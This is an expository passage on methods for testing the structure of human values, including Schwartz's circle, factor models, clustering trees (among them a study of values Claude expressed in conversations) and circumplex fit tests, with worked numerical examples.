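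The more homogeneous items also cover less of each value. The two new items for tradition are about being modest and being satisfied with what one has, and the two for universalism are about equal treatment and justice. Knoppen and Saris concede that these pairs measure humility and equality. The last column of the table therefore shows that humility is distinct from conformity, but it doesn't show whether tradition is distinct from conformity.

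### From ten broad values to narrower ones

The longer questionnaire did not support ten clean factors either. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013), in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, tested all ten at once on 395 of the German students. Analysts summarise the gap between observed and implied correlations by a statistic called chi-square, and compare it with the model's degrees of freedom, the number of correlations it has to spare. One index of misfit, the RMSEA, is

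RMSEA = √( (χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)) )

where N is the number of people. With a chi-square of 2,111 and 695 degrees of freedom, it comes to √(1416/(695 × 394)) = .072. A perfect model would score 0, and many researchers accept values up to .06 or .08. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than one in which no items correlate. It was .83, where 1 is perfect and .90 is a lenient minimum. A program that searches for errors in such models flagged 78 possible ones, and the researchers rejected the model.

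The researchers checked each value and each pair of neighbouring values, and found items that belonged elsewhere and values that combined distinct goals. The item about listening to people who are different was meant to measure universalism but depended mainly on benevolence. The two parts of tradition, following custom and being humble, correlated at only about .3. The researchers proposed 15 narrower values and kept the circular order. To show that the narrower values were useful, they reported that valuing nature predicted ten environmental behaviours and intentions better than the broad universalism score did. The differences were small. For buying produce grown without chemical pesticides, the correlation was .31 with the broad score and .37 with the narrower one.

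Schwartz co-authored both this paper and the one that had merged values, so the word "dispute" overstates their disagreement. *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40* (2012) also distinguished 15 values, though not quite the same ones, in a Polish sample of 10,439 people and located them on a scaling map.

Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz’ Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, checked whether the students' results held for the general population. Among 1,966 Germans aged 14 to 95, achievement, security, universalism and self-direction each split into two parts, and wealth grouped with achievement, as before. Conformity did not split as it had among the students.

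They then tried new items on 325 students in Frankfurt, with three items for each of 11 values (universalism counted as two). The first model had a CFI of .88. Dropping two items and allowing for an overlap in content between two others raised the CFI to .93, with an RMSEA of .05. No two factors correlated above .58. Power and achievement correlated at .37, and conformity and tradition at .34.

Better items can therefore keep the values distinct, at least in this sample. But the researchers adjusted the model to fit the same students they tested it on, and did not repeat the test on new ones. They had also narrowed several values in advance, for example by measuring only the ambition side of achievement and the obedience side of conformity. The result supports 11 fairly specific values better than it does the original ten.

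New items also cannot improve data that has already been collected. In *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe*, Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) analysed six rounds of the European Social Survey and could still separate only seven values, even when they allowed some items to depend on more than one factor.

Distinct factors need not conflict. In Beierlein and her colleagues' final model, 47 of the 55 correlations between factors were positive, and the most negative was only -.23, between conformity and power. These were raw ratings, so a general tendency to rate values highly may have hidden some opposition. In the population sample, whose scores the researchers had centred, power and security correlated at -.74, compared with .06 among the Frankfurt students. The items and participants also differed, so centring may not explain the whole gap. The -.74 is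 still hard to reconcile with Schwartz's circle, which places power and security side by side. Dropping two unsuitable items only weakened the correlation to -.65.

### Rival sets of dimensions

Some researchers merged Schwartz's ten values and others split them, but neither group rejected the circle, because merging joins neighbouring wedges and splitting divides a wedge. Other researchers identified value dimensions without starting from Schwartz's ten values.

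Rokeach asked people to rank his values in two lists of 18, one of goals in life and one of ways to behave. In his own factor analysis, seven factors covered only about 40% of the variation, and he concluded that the list could not be reduced much. Later attempts by Feather and Peay in 1975 and Johnston in 1995 did not produce an agreed set of factors. Ranking may be part of the reason. Because ranks have a fixed total, the correlations within each list must average -1/17, which leaves little room for a broad factor on which many values load together. The lack of an agreed set is not evidence against a circular structure, since Rokeach's items have also been arranged in a circle. According to Saris and colleagues, Schwartz and Bilsky ignored his division into two lists and found seven regions in a circular order: enjoyment, achievement, restrictive conformity, security, concern for others,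 maturity and self-direction.

Ronald Inglehart's two dimensions describe countries. He and Wayne Baker analysed answers to ten questions from the World Values Survey in 65 societies. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational views and is based on questions about God, obedience, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression and is based on questions about economic security, happiness, trust, homosexuality and signing petitions. Many of these questions concern attitudes or behaviour rather than values.

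Correlations between countries can also differ from those between people. Religious people might be more trusting than their neighbours even if religious countries are less trusting than secular ones. Inglehart's country-level dimensions therefore don't contradict Schwartz's circle of individual values, and they aren't another way of dividing it. They are a more direct alternative to Schwartz's separate theory of cultures, which Dülmer and colleagues describe as a circle of seven orientations. Schwartz derived the orientations from problems that every society has to solve, while Inglehart inferred his dimensions from the data.

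In dictionary-based studies, researchers try to avoid building a theory into the questionnaire. They collect a language's words for values, ask people how far each is a guiding principle in their lives, and run an exploratory factor analysis. In 2002, Aavik and Allik found six factors in Estonian: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation. De Raad and van Oudenhoven reported eight for Dutch in 2008. The labels largely overlap with Schwartz's values, but the structure is different. If benevolence and self-enhancement are uncorrelated factors, how much someone cares about one does not predict how much they care about the other, whereas Schwartz expects them to conflict. Taken literally, this contradicts his circular model. However, researchers usually choose a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated, and raw ratings can hide opposition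 between values, so the method may partly explain the independence.

Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory sorts values by two questions. Do they serve personal goals, social goals or both, and do they express a need to survive or a need to thrive? This gives a grid of six groups:

| | Personal | Central (both) | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving | Excitement: emotion, pleasure | Suprapersonal: knowledge, beauty | Interactive: affection, belonging |
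| Survival | Promotion: power, success | Existence: health, stability | Normative: obedience, tradition |

Gouveia, Milfont and Guerra tested the functional theory in 2014 with confirmatory factor analysis and scaling in Brazilian samples, and reported support for both the six groups of values and their arrangement. Like Schwartz, they expect excitement to lie far from obedience and tradition, but they disagree with him about where to place values such as health and stability. Schwartz counts these as security, on the edge of his circle. Gouveia rejects the circle and places them between the personal and the social values, as a basis for both.

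Moral foundations theory describes five concerns, or foundations, that people consider when they judge right and wrong: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2011, Graham, Nosek and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis that grouped care and fairness into an "individualising" factor, which protects individuals, and the other three into a "binding" factor, which holds groups together. In confirmatory tests, however, five factors fit better than two. The individualising foundations resemble universalism and benevolence, and the binding ones resemble tradition, conformity and security. These two groups of values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so he would expect them to oppose each other less strongly than values on opposite sides. The theory has no foundation for achievement, stimulation or pleasure, which leaves about half of the circle untested.

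## Nested groups: four higher-order values and cluster trees

Moral foundations theory is a small hierarchy because it places five narrow concerns inside two broad groups. This kind of hierarchy is called a taxonomy. Schwartz uses one too when he counts conformity, a narrow value, as part of conservation, a broad one. In research on values, "hierarchy" can also mean a ranking by importance. Anna, for example, ranks achievement highest and universalism lowest. Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs ranks needs by which ones people satisfy first. A hierarchy can also be a tree of nested groups that a computer builds from a table of similarities.

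Rankings describe how important values are, not how they are organised, so only taxonomies and computed trees are alternatives to the circle and factor models. These two differ as evidence because data can contradict a taxonomy written in advance, but a clustering program will produce a tree from any data.

### Four groups and the values between them

Schwartz's circle divides into four broad groups, or *higher-order values*. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Each group is a sector of the circle and borders two others. Three of the four borders have a value on them: hedonism between openness and self-enhancement, face between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence. A pure tree would have to put each of these three values on only one branch.

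### Testing three levels at once

Cieciuch and colleagues tested whether the 19 narrower values fit inside the older ten, and whether those fit inside the four groups. They used answers that Schwartz and colleagues had already collected for their 2012 study, from 3,261 people in nine countries, and gave each country equal weight. Their confirmatory factor analysis had three steps:

1. The 48 items kept from the 2012 study load on the 19 values.
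2. Thirteen of the 19 values load on six broader ones. The three kinds of universalism load on universalism, for example, and the two kinds of power on power. The other six values (stimulation, hedonism, achievement, tradition, face and humility) have no subdivisions and move up unchanged.
3. The resulting 12 values load on the four groups. Hedonism, face and humility may each load on the two groups they lie between.

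The researchers then had to add two links, from achievement to openness and from conformity to self-transcendence. The resulting model had an acceptable RMSEA of .055, but its CFI of .884 was below the usual minimum of .90. They accepted the model anyway, following methodologists who advise that the CFI tends to fall in very complex models, even correct ones.

Five of the 12 middle-level values therefore depend on two groups, where strict nesting would allow only one. In each case, the two groups are neighbours on the circle, as Schwartz's theory predicts. Hedonism depended very little on self-enhancement, while humility depended more on self-transcendence than on its other group, and face more on conservation. These results fit four sectors of a circle that overlap at their edges better than they fit four separate groups.

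The model fits the data only moderately well, and the analysis is not a strong test of the four groups because the researchers did not report how well any rival grouping would fit. They also let the four groups correlate freely, so the model could have fitted just as well if opposite groups had correlated positively. In fact, self-transcendence and self-enhancement had a small negative correlation.

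### Building a tree by hand

*Hierarchical clustering* starts without any groups. In its most common form, agglomerative clustering, every value begins as a group of one, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. (Researchers can cluster people by their values in the same way.) The input is a table of distances, which researchers can get from correlations, for instance by subtracting each correlation from 1. Here is an invented table for five values that follow one another around the circle:

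| | Stimulation | Hedonism | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 4 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Stimulation | | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Hedonism | | | 7 | 8 |
| Achievement | | | | 3 |

1. Achievement and power are closest, so they merge at a distance of 3.
2. Self-direction and stimulation merge at 4.
3. Hedonism now has to join one of the two pairs. Its average distance from self-direction and stimulation is (9 + 5)/2 = 7, and from achievement and power it is (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5. It joins self-direction and stimulation at 7.
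4. The two remaining groups merge at the average of the six distances between them, (12 + 14 + 10 + 12 + 7 + 8)/6 = 10.5.

The tree has one branch for openness to change, with hedonism attached, and another for self-enhancement.

Step 3 depends on a *linkage rule*, which defines the distance between groups. The example uses average linkage. Single linkage uses the shortest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, which also puts hedonism with openness (5 against 7). Complete linkage uses the longest distance. Hedonism is then 9 from the openness pair and 8 from the self-enhancement pair, so it joins the self-enhancement pair instead, even though the table is unchanged. Ward's method, also popular, merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total spread within groups.

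### What a tree leaves out

In the finished tree, the distance between two values is the height at which their branches meet. With average linkage, hedonism and achievement meet at 10.5, and so do self-direction and power, although the first pair was 7 apart in the original table and the second was 14. The tree gives every pair that spans the two merged groups the same distance, so it no longer shows that hedonism lies next to achievement.

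Mathematicians call distances of this kind *ultrametric*. For any three values x, y and z, they satisfy

d(x, z) ≤ max( d(x, y), d(y, z) )

In the tree, the two largest distances among any three values are equal. For self-direction, hedonism and achievement, the original distances are 7, 9 and 12, while the tree distances are 7, 10.5 and 10.5.

The *cophenetic correlation* measures how well a tree preserves the original distances by correlating them, over all pairs, with the distances read off the tree. For the ten pairs in the example, it is .80 with average linkage and .76 with complete linkage. Both trees therefore follow the table fairly well, although they place hedonism differently.

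A clustering program will build a tree even when the data have no nested structure. Suppose that self-direction, power, security and benevolence are evenly spaced around a circle, in that order, with neighbours 1 unit apart and opposites 2 units apart. All four pairs of neighbours are equally close, so the program has to choose arbitrarily which pair to join first. If it joins self-direction and power, security and benevolence form the other branch. If it joins power and security, the other branch is benevolence and self-direction.

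The first tree resembles Schwartz's division between personal and social focus, and the second resembles his division between self-protection and growth. Both are reasonable ways to divide the circle of values in half, but either tree on its own would suggest that the values fall into two natural groups. Clustering would produce a tree even from random numbers. The cophenetic correlation is only .50 for each tree, which would give a researcher who calculated it reason to doubt the grouping.

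### Trees of human goals

Psychologists have built large trees of this kind from people's judgements of similarity. In *A Hierarchical Taxonomy of Human Goals* (2001), Chulef, Read and Walsh asked people to sort 135 goals into groups, then clustered the results. Stephen Read argues that such a tree gives researchers a principled way to measure motives at whatever level of detail they need.

The 2001 tree had no explicit levels, came from a narrow sample, and included few things that people want to avoid. Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, expanded the list to 161 goals, adding goals such as avoiding rejection and avoiding impure acts. Rating every pair for similarity would have taken 12,880 judgements, so they used sorting again. On a screen, 489 people in the United States dragged the goals into as many piles as they liked. The researchers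 counted how often each pair of goals was in the same pile and used these counts to cluster the goals by Ward's method.

The tree had three main branches. *Meaning* contained morality, religion and self-actualisation. *Communion* contained social relations, family, health and the avoidance of harm and conflict. *Agency* contained mastery, competence, and success in work and money. These branches divided into nine groups, which divided further into 44.

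The computer produced the order of the merges, but three of the authors chose the levels. They settled on the 44 narrowest groups after some debate. For the levels in between, they drew evenly spaced lines across the diagram and tried different numbers of lines until the groups looked meaningful. The number of levels and the number of groups in each are therefore partly matters of taste. The paper gives no measure of how closely the tree matches the counts.

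Some goals also fell into surprising groups. Power joined friendship and intimacy under communion, a placement the researchers call an anomaly, and helping others joined morality under meaning.

Lists of goals like these have proved useful for prediction. Talevich and colleagues report that Brougham and Walsh asked older adults how retirement would affect the goals from the 2001 list. The answers explained 20% of the variation in retirement plans beyond what age, health and wealth explained. But larger and smaller subsets of the goals predicted about equally well, so the result is better evidence for the list than for its arrangement in a tree.

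### Trees built from text

Language models can now do the sorting, which makes much longer lists possible. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied conversations with Claude, the company's language model. They took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A Claude model then named each value the assistant expressed in these conversations, using one to four words. This gave 3,307 distinct values, such as "transparency" and "healthy boundaries".

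To arrange the values, the researchers used an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then divided the values into neighbourhoods with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A language model proposed broader categories for each neighbourhood and removed duplicates, and the procedure assigned every value to a category. The researchers repeated these steps with the categories, then edited names and descriptions by hand.

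The 3,307 values became 266 groups, then 26, then five:

| Top-level group | Share of value expressions |
|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% |
| Epistemic (about knowledge and reasoning) | 22.2% |
| Social | 21.4% |
| Protective | 13.9% |
| Personal | 11.1% |

The researchers specified five top-level groups and four levels in advance, so the data did not determine these numbers. The paper also reports that human reviewers agreed with the extracted values in 98.8% of cases, based on a check of 80 conversations. The reviewers judged whether the named values fitted what the assistant had written, not whether the algorithm had put those values in the right groups.

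Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, adapted the method to ordinary people's dilemmas. They took 5,728 posts from four Reddit advice forums. Each post described a choice between two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. They used the language model GPT-4o to label each option with the main value behind it, in this case fulfilment and stability, which produced 2,288 distinct values.

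Both studies planned the size of each level with the same formula:

n(l) / n(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here n(l) is the number of groups at level l, n_base the number of values at the bottom, n_top the number of groups wanted at the top, and L the number of levels. Chen and colleagues chose four top groups and four levels, so each level should have (4/2288)^(1/3), or about 12%, as many groups as the one below. That gives about 276, 33 and 4 groups. After merging groups with nearly identical names, they had 175, 33 and 4.

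They named the top groups *Exploration & Growth*, *Security & Stability*, *Achievement & Impact* and *Benevolence & Connection*, and matched them to openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. They take this as a sign that their framework is consistent with established theory.

The algorithm doesn't guarantee this match, since Huang and colleagues used much the same one and got five groups that look quite different. Much of that difference probably comes from the material, because an assistant's work calls for values such as clarity and thoroughness. But Chen and colleagues had asked for four groups, and GPT-4o, which named them, was probably trained on a good deal of text about Schwartz's theory. Chen and colleagues also made the match by comparing the groups' meanings, without testing whether the groups they paired with Schwartz's opposites conflict more than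 the others.

To check the tree, two of the authors independently assigned a random fifth of the bottom-level values, 458 in all, to the four top groups. They agreed on 423, and the algorithm's assignment matched theirs for 96.7% of those, or about 409. This figure excludes the 35 values they disagreed on, which are probably the ones near the borders between the groups. If we counted all 35 as failures, the rate would be about 89%.

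This is still high, and it shows the algorithm sorts labels much as a person would when given the same four headings. Three or six headings might have worked equally well.

### Topic or motivation?

A tree of this kind may group words by topic rather than by what motivates people. Talevich and colleagues told participants to set aside their own values and sort the goals "on the basis of common themes, or topics".

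Several placements seem to result from this. "Providing for one's family" was grouped with making a lot of money, not with being a good parent. Obeying one's parents joined receiving help from them, while being conventional went to a separate group about stability. Making friends and avoiding other people are nearly opposite aims, but both fall under communion, presumably because both are about other people.

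The researchers defend their choice with a distinction from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski. The importance of a person's goals determines how they divide limited time and effort among them, while the similarity of the goals shows how they relate as concepts. On this view, the structure of motives is conceptual and separate from their importance. This is a reasonable use of the word "structure", but it differs from Schwartz's, which concerns the values that people can pursue together.

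Schwartz puts power and morality on opposite sides of his circle, whereas Talevich and colleagues find them on separate branches of the tree and conclude that they are unrelated. But their method could hardly have shown an opposition, because two goals that nobody puts in the same pile get a count of zero whether they conflict or are unrelated. The tree therefore isn't evidence against the opposition that Schwartz found in ratings of importance.

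Some evidence suggests that grouping goals by meaning produces different groups from grouping them by rated importance. Talevich and colleagues report that Wicker and others had people rate how much they wanted each of 56 goals, and the resulting groups did not bring together goals with similar meanings. Talevich and colleagues took this as a reason to avoid importance ratings. It also means that a tree based on similarity of meaning may not show which goals people value together.

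The objection applies even more directly to the trees built from text, because the embedding model processes only the wording of the labels and descriptions. If "thoroughness" and "efficiency" constantly conflicted in Claude's answers, they would be no further apart in the tree. Huang and colleagues also list "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy" as separate values, and regard this sensitivity to context as a strength of the taxonomy. Schwartz defines a value as something that applies across situations, so these could be a single value applied in a hospital, an office and a school.

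Meaning and motivation overlap. Ambition and success, for example, are similar in meaning, and people who value one tend to value the other, so a tree based on meaning will often put compatible values together. The Reddit dilemmas suggest that such a tree is a much worse guide to conflict. Chen and colleagues counted which of their 33 mid-level values people had to choose between. On the career forum, the most common choice was between stability and growth, which fits the opposition between conservation and openness. On the forums about friendship and those for asking men or women for advice, security most often competed with respect or connection. If the researchers matched their values to Schwartz's correctly, security and connection belong to neighbouring groups, not opposite ones.

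The forum for advice from women also had security against stability among its five most common conflicts. Judging by their names, both values belong to the group *Security & Stability*. The ranking uses raw counts, and security comes up so often that it would conflict with many values by chance. Even so, people on that forum regularly had to choose between two values that the tree places close together.

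## How data can tell a circle from factors and from a tree

Researchers can draw a circular map, extract factors and build a tree from the same table of correlations, and each may look convincing. The map is especially weak evidence. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, cite work showing that multidimensional scaling, which produces such maps, is biased towards circular arrangements. *A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (2007) reports that scaling seemed to confirm Schwartz's circle, while stricter tests on French and Swiss respondents gave it little support. To choose between the models, researchers have to look at pairs of values for which the models predict different correlations.

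### Three predictions for eight values

This example uses two values from each of Schwartz's quadrants, spaced around a circle at 45-degree steps. It leaves out hedonism and tradition to keep the numbers simple.

| Quadrant | Values and their angles |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction 0°, stimulation 45° |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement 90°, power 135° |
| Conservation | Security 180°, conformity 225° |
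| Self-transcendence | Benevolence 270°, universalism 315° |

In the simplest circular model, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Self-direction then correlates at .71 with stimulation, 0 with achievement, -.71 with power and -1 with security. Continuing around the circle, it correlates at -.71 with conformity, 0 with benevolence and .71 with universalism. Every other value has the same series of correlations with the values that follow it around the circle.

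For the factor model, suppose two uncorrelated factors. One runs from openness to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Each value loads at 1 or -1 on its own factor and at 0 on the other. Values in the same quadrant then correlate at 1, values in opposite quadrants at -1, and all other pairs at 0.

Average-linkage clustering can build a tree from the circle's correlations. It first merges the two values in each quadrant, at a correlation of .71. It then joins openness with self-enhancement and conservation with self-transcendence, both at an average correlation of 0, and finally joins the two halves at an average of -.43.

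The eight values form 28 pairs:

| Kind of pair | Example | Number | Circle | Two factors | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in one quadrant | Self-direction, stimulation | 4 | .71 | 1 | .71 |
| Neighbours across a border | Stimulation, achievement | 4 | .71 | 0 | 0 or -.43 |
| 90° apart | Self-direction, achievement | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 or -.43 |
| 135° apart, adjacent quadrants | Self-direction, power | 4 | -.71 | 0 | 0 or -.43 |
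| 135° apart, opposite quadrants | Stimulation, security | 4 | -.71 | -1 | -.43 |
| 180° apart | Self-direction, security | 4 | -1 | -1 | -.43 |

The four pairs of neighbouring values that cross a border between quadrants are the most useful for telling the models apart. For example, the circle places stimulation as close to achievement as to self-direction. In the other two models, stimulation and achievement are no closer than any other pair from openness and self-enhancement. Self-direction and power are almost as informative. They sit at the far ends of the same two quadrants, and only the circle predicts that they are further apart than the other pairs from those quadrants. The circle and the two-factor model make identical predictions for 12 of the 28 pairs.

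*Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture* reports data that follow a circle. Its questionnaire covers how people treat each other at work, and its eight scales were designed to sit 45 degrees apart. Neighbouring scales all correlated between .52 and .64, so there were no gaps that would split the scales into four separate pairs. Scales 90 degrees apart correlated between -.02 and .14, and opposites between -.46 and -.82. However, the researcher had divided the circle into 16 segments and picked four items from each. The even spread is therefore partly due to how the items were chosen, and other items on the same subject might have left gaps.

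### Looser trees

Some trees allow branches of different lengths, so one border pair can still be close. If stimulation and achievement both have short branches, they will be closer to each other than self-direction and power are. But stimulation's short branch should also put it closer than self-direction to every value outside their group, including universalism. On the circle, self-direction is closer to universalism than stimulation is. Such a tree can therefore reproduce the circle's pattern at one border but not at all four.

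Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982), in *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, compared such trees with flat maps. They generated artificial distances from one model or the other, added noise, and fitted both models to the result. The model that had produced the data fitted better at every noise level. It also helped to check how skewed the raw distances were and how many sets of three items formed a triangle with two long sides and one short one.

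The example shows both features. In the tree, 16 of the 28 pairs are at the greatest distance, compared with four on the circle. Self-direction, stimulation and achievement form a triangle with one short side and two equal long ones in the tree, but on the circle stimulation lies midway between the other two. When Pruzansky and her colleagues examined about 20 sets of real data, most of them clearly favoured either a tree or a map.

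*Extended Similarity Trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) relaxed the tree further by letting groups overlap. Stimulation could then belong to one group with self-direction and to another with achievement. If all four border pairs form such groups, the result is a ring of eight overlapping pairs, which is hard to distinguish from a circle. Evidence from border pairs can therefore count against strict nesting, but not against every model called a tree.

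### A perfect circle has two factors

The circle and the factor model are more closely related than their names suggest. Draw each value as an arrow of length 1. An arrow at angle a ends at the point (cos a, sin a), and one at angle b ends at (cos b, sin b). The cosine of the angle between two arrows of length 1 is the sum of the products of their coordinates, so

cos(a - b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b

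In a model with two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two values is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. If each value's loadings are cos a and sin a, where a is its angle on the circle, the factor model reproduces the circle exactly. For example, stimulation has loadings of .71 and .71 and achievement has loadings of 0 and 1, so their correlation is .71 × 0 + .71 × 1 = .71, the same as in the circle model.

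A finding that two factors explain the correlations between values is therefore no evidence against a circle. What matters is where the loadings lie:

| | Spread evenly | Bunched on the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Stimulation | .71, .71 | 1, 0 |
| Achievement | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Power | -.71, .71 | 0, 1 |

The other four values have the same loadings with the signs reversed. Psychologists call the bunched pattern *simple structure*, and many rotation methods search for it. If an analyst dropped every item that loads on both factors, the evenly spread set would lose stimulation, power, conformity and universalism. The remaining four values would lie on the two axes, so the evidence for the circle would be lost.

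The same problem arises when researchers average their data into the four higher-order values before analysing them. Four points spaced 90 degrees apart lie both on a circle and on two axes, so no test can distinguish the two patterns.

Researchers can also specify in advance the loadings that a circle implies. *Bayesian and Maximum-Likelihood Modeling and Higher-Level Scores of Interpersonal Problems* does this for a questionnaire about difficulties with other people. The method lets the loadings deviate slightly from those values to fit the data, then measures how closely they match the ideal circle.

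### Browne's correlation function

A cosine is only one of the ways in which similarity can fall with distance around a circle. The statistician Michael Browne proposed a more general function in 1992:

ρ(θ) = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ cos 2θ + … + βₘ cos mθ

Here θ is the angle between two values, and ρ(θ) is their correlation after removing what the circle does not explain. The weights β are zero or positive and add up to 1. The model predicts that the observed correlation between values i and j is ζᵢζⱼρ(θ), where each ζ measures how strongly that value depends on the circle.

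If β₁ is 1, the function is the plain cosine. The constant β₀ represents what all the values share, such as a tendency to rate everything as important. With β₀ = .3 and β₁ = .7, neighbours correlate at .79, values 90 degrees apart at .30, and opposites at -.40. With β₀ = .8 and β₁ = .2, even opposites correlate at .60. A circular order therefore does not imply that opposite values conflict. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that they may be negatively related, positively related or unrelated.

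The plain cosine needs two factors. The constant adds one more, and each later term adds another two. With the later terms, the correlation can, for example, fall steeply between neighbours and then level off. Values can therefore be in circular order and still need more than two factors.

Researchers fit several versions of the model. The strictest, the *circulant* model, requires equal spacing and the same ζ for every value. The *quasi-circumplex* model lets both the spacing and ζ vary. Schwartz never claimed that his values are equally spaced, so Steinmetz and colleagues regard the quasi-circumplex as the right test of his theory.

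Whether a model requires equal spacing around the circle can decide the result. The guide to circumplex, a software package for these analyses, uses answers from 1,166 undergraduates to a questionnaire with eight scales on interpersonal problems. An earlier analysis of these data found that the strictest model fitted badly, with a CFI of .824 and an RMSEA of .169. Dropping the requirement of equal spacing raised the CFI to .958 and lowered the RMSEA to .098. The scales keep their order around the circle but are unevenly spaced.

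Standards for a good fit also vary. The workplace questionnaire's strictest model had an RMSEA of .12. Its developer accepted this under a lenient limit of .13 for restrictive circular models, but by the conventional benchmarks in the circumplex guide, anything above about .10 is poor.

Because a quasi-circumplex allows unequal spacing between values, it can place self-direction and stimulation at the same angle, achievement and power together 90 degrees away, and so on around the circle. It then reproduces the bunched two-factor model perfectly. A good fit for the quasi-circumplex is therefore compatible with four separate clusters, and readers need the estimated angles to know whether any values lie between them.

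### Gaps, distance from the centre and rotation

Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, list what a circle requires. The variables must be related to one another, and two dimensions must describe them best. Some variables must fall between any pair of axes, ideally at equal spacing. All must lie equally far from the centre, and every rotation of the axes must be equally good. They then examine ten tests of these properties, including the following three.

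The *gap test* computes the variance of the angles between neighbouring values, in radians. If eight values are evenly spaced, every gap is the same and the variance is 0. If they bunch on the axes, the gaps alternate between 0 and 90 degrees and the variance is .62.

The *Fisher test* checks the distance from the centre. If a value's loadings are φ₁ and φ₂, its distance is

r = √(φ₁² + φ₂²)

and the test divides the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The evenly spread and the bunched loadings both score 0, because every value in either pattern is at distance 1. The test detects an ellipse instead. If the loadings on one factor shrink to .7 of their full size and those on the other to .5, the eight values score about .12.

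The *rotation test* turns the axes in small steps. At each step, it calculates the variance of each value's two squared loadings and sums these variances across all values. The variance is .5 for a value on an axis, whose squared loadings are 1 and 0, and 0 for a value midway between the axes, whose squared loadings are both .5. For eight evenly spaced values, the total stays at 2 however the axes turn. For the bunched values, the total varies from 4 when the axes run through the clusters to 0 when they run midway between them. The standard deviation of the totals divided by their mean is 0 for the even circle and .71 for the bunched values.

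Acton and Revelle tried all ten tests on 384 artificial datasets with known structures. Five tests failed, including two that measure how far each variable lies from its ideal position. The Fisher test distinguished circles from ellipses, and in the simulations a score below .10 almost always meant equal axes. The other four, including the gap and rotation tests, distinguished spread-out variables from bunched ones.

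Most of the successful tests worked better after the researchers centred each simulated person's answers. When all the variables shared a strong common factor, one test gave a false positive for a circle on bunched raw data, and centring corrected the error.

The published cutoffs do not apply to eight values, because Acton and Revelle simulated 64 or 128 variables. With raw scores, they found that a gap variance below .01 was almost certain evidence of a spread structure. The developers of circumplex repeated the simulation with eight variables and got a cutoff of .35. Even if the two values in each quadrant were only 20 degrees apart, with gaps of 70 degrees between quadrants, the variance would be .19 and the values would pass. The test can rule out values that sit exactly on two axes, but it could easily miss looser clusters.

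### Two predictions that overlap

Researchers often compare the measured similarities directly with a *theory matrix*, the table of similarities that a theory predicts, without estimating loadings. For the circle, the 28 entries are the cosines of the angles between values. For the four quadrants, the entries can be 1 for values in the same quadrant, 0 for adjacent quadrants and -1 for opposite quadrants. The bunched factor model predicts these same correlations.

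The theory matrices for the circle and the quadrants correlate at .795 over the 28 pairs. Data that follow the circle perfectly will therefore correlate at about .8 with the quadrant matrix, and vice versa. A high correlation with one matrix is little evidence against the other, and a study that tests only one cannot determine which structure is responsible for the agreement.

The remedy is to fit both at once, as in a regression that predicts the measured similarities from the two matrices together. Suppose the measurements correlate at .70 with the circle and at .60 with the quadrants. The standardised weights are

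- circle: (.70 - .795 × .60) / (1 - .795²) = .61
- quadrants: (.60 - .795 × .70) / (1 - .795²) = .12

The circle alone explains 49% of the variation in the similarities, the quadrants alone explain 36%, and the two together explain 49.5%. Almost all of the quadrants' .60 correlation with the similarities therefore comes from their overlap with the circle.

The overlap also makes the standard errors of the weights about 1.65 times as large as they would be if the two matrices were unrelated. A modest difference between the weights, such as .40 against .30, would not be enough to prefer one model over the other.

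### How centring creates opposites

Centring helps researchers detect a circle, but it also produces negative similarities. Take n value vectors, subtract their average from each, and call the results u₁ to uₙ. They now add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

0 = |u₁ + … + uₙ|² = Σ |uᵢ|² + Σ uᵢ · uⱼ

The last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different vectors, of which there are n(n - 1). If every centred vector has the same length L, the squared lengths add up to nL², and the products to n(n - 1)L² times the mean cosine. Setting the total to zero gives

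mean cosine = -1/(n - 1)

Centred survey ratings follow the same formula. Each value's scores across a sample form a vector with one number per person, so subtracting each person's mean from their scores is the same as subtracting the average vector from each value's vector.

After centring, the mean cosine between pairs of eight vectors is -.14, whatever the vectors represent. If every pair has a cosine of .9 before centring, every pair has a cosine of -.14 afterwards, and the same happens if the vectors start at right angles to each other.

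With two vectors, subtracting their mean from each always makes their correlation -1. *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) shows this with simulated brain responses to faces and houses. The two patterns correlated at .3 before centring and -1 afterwards.

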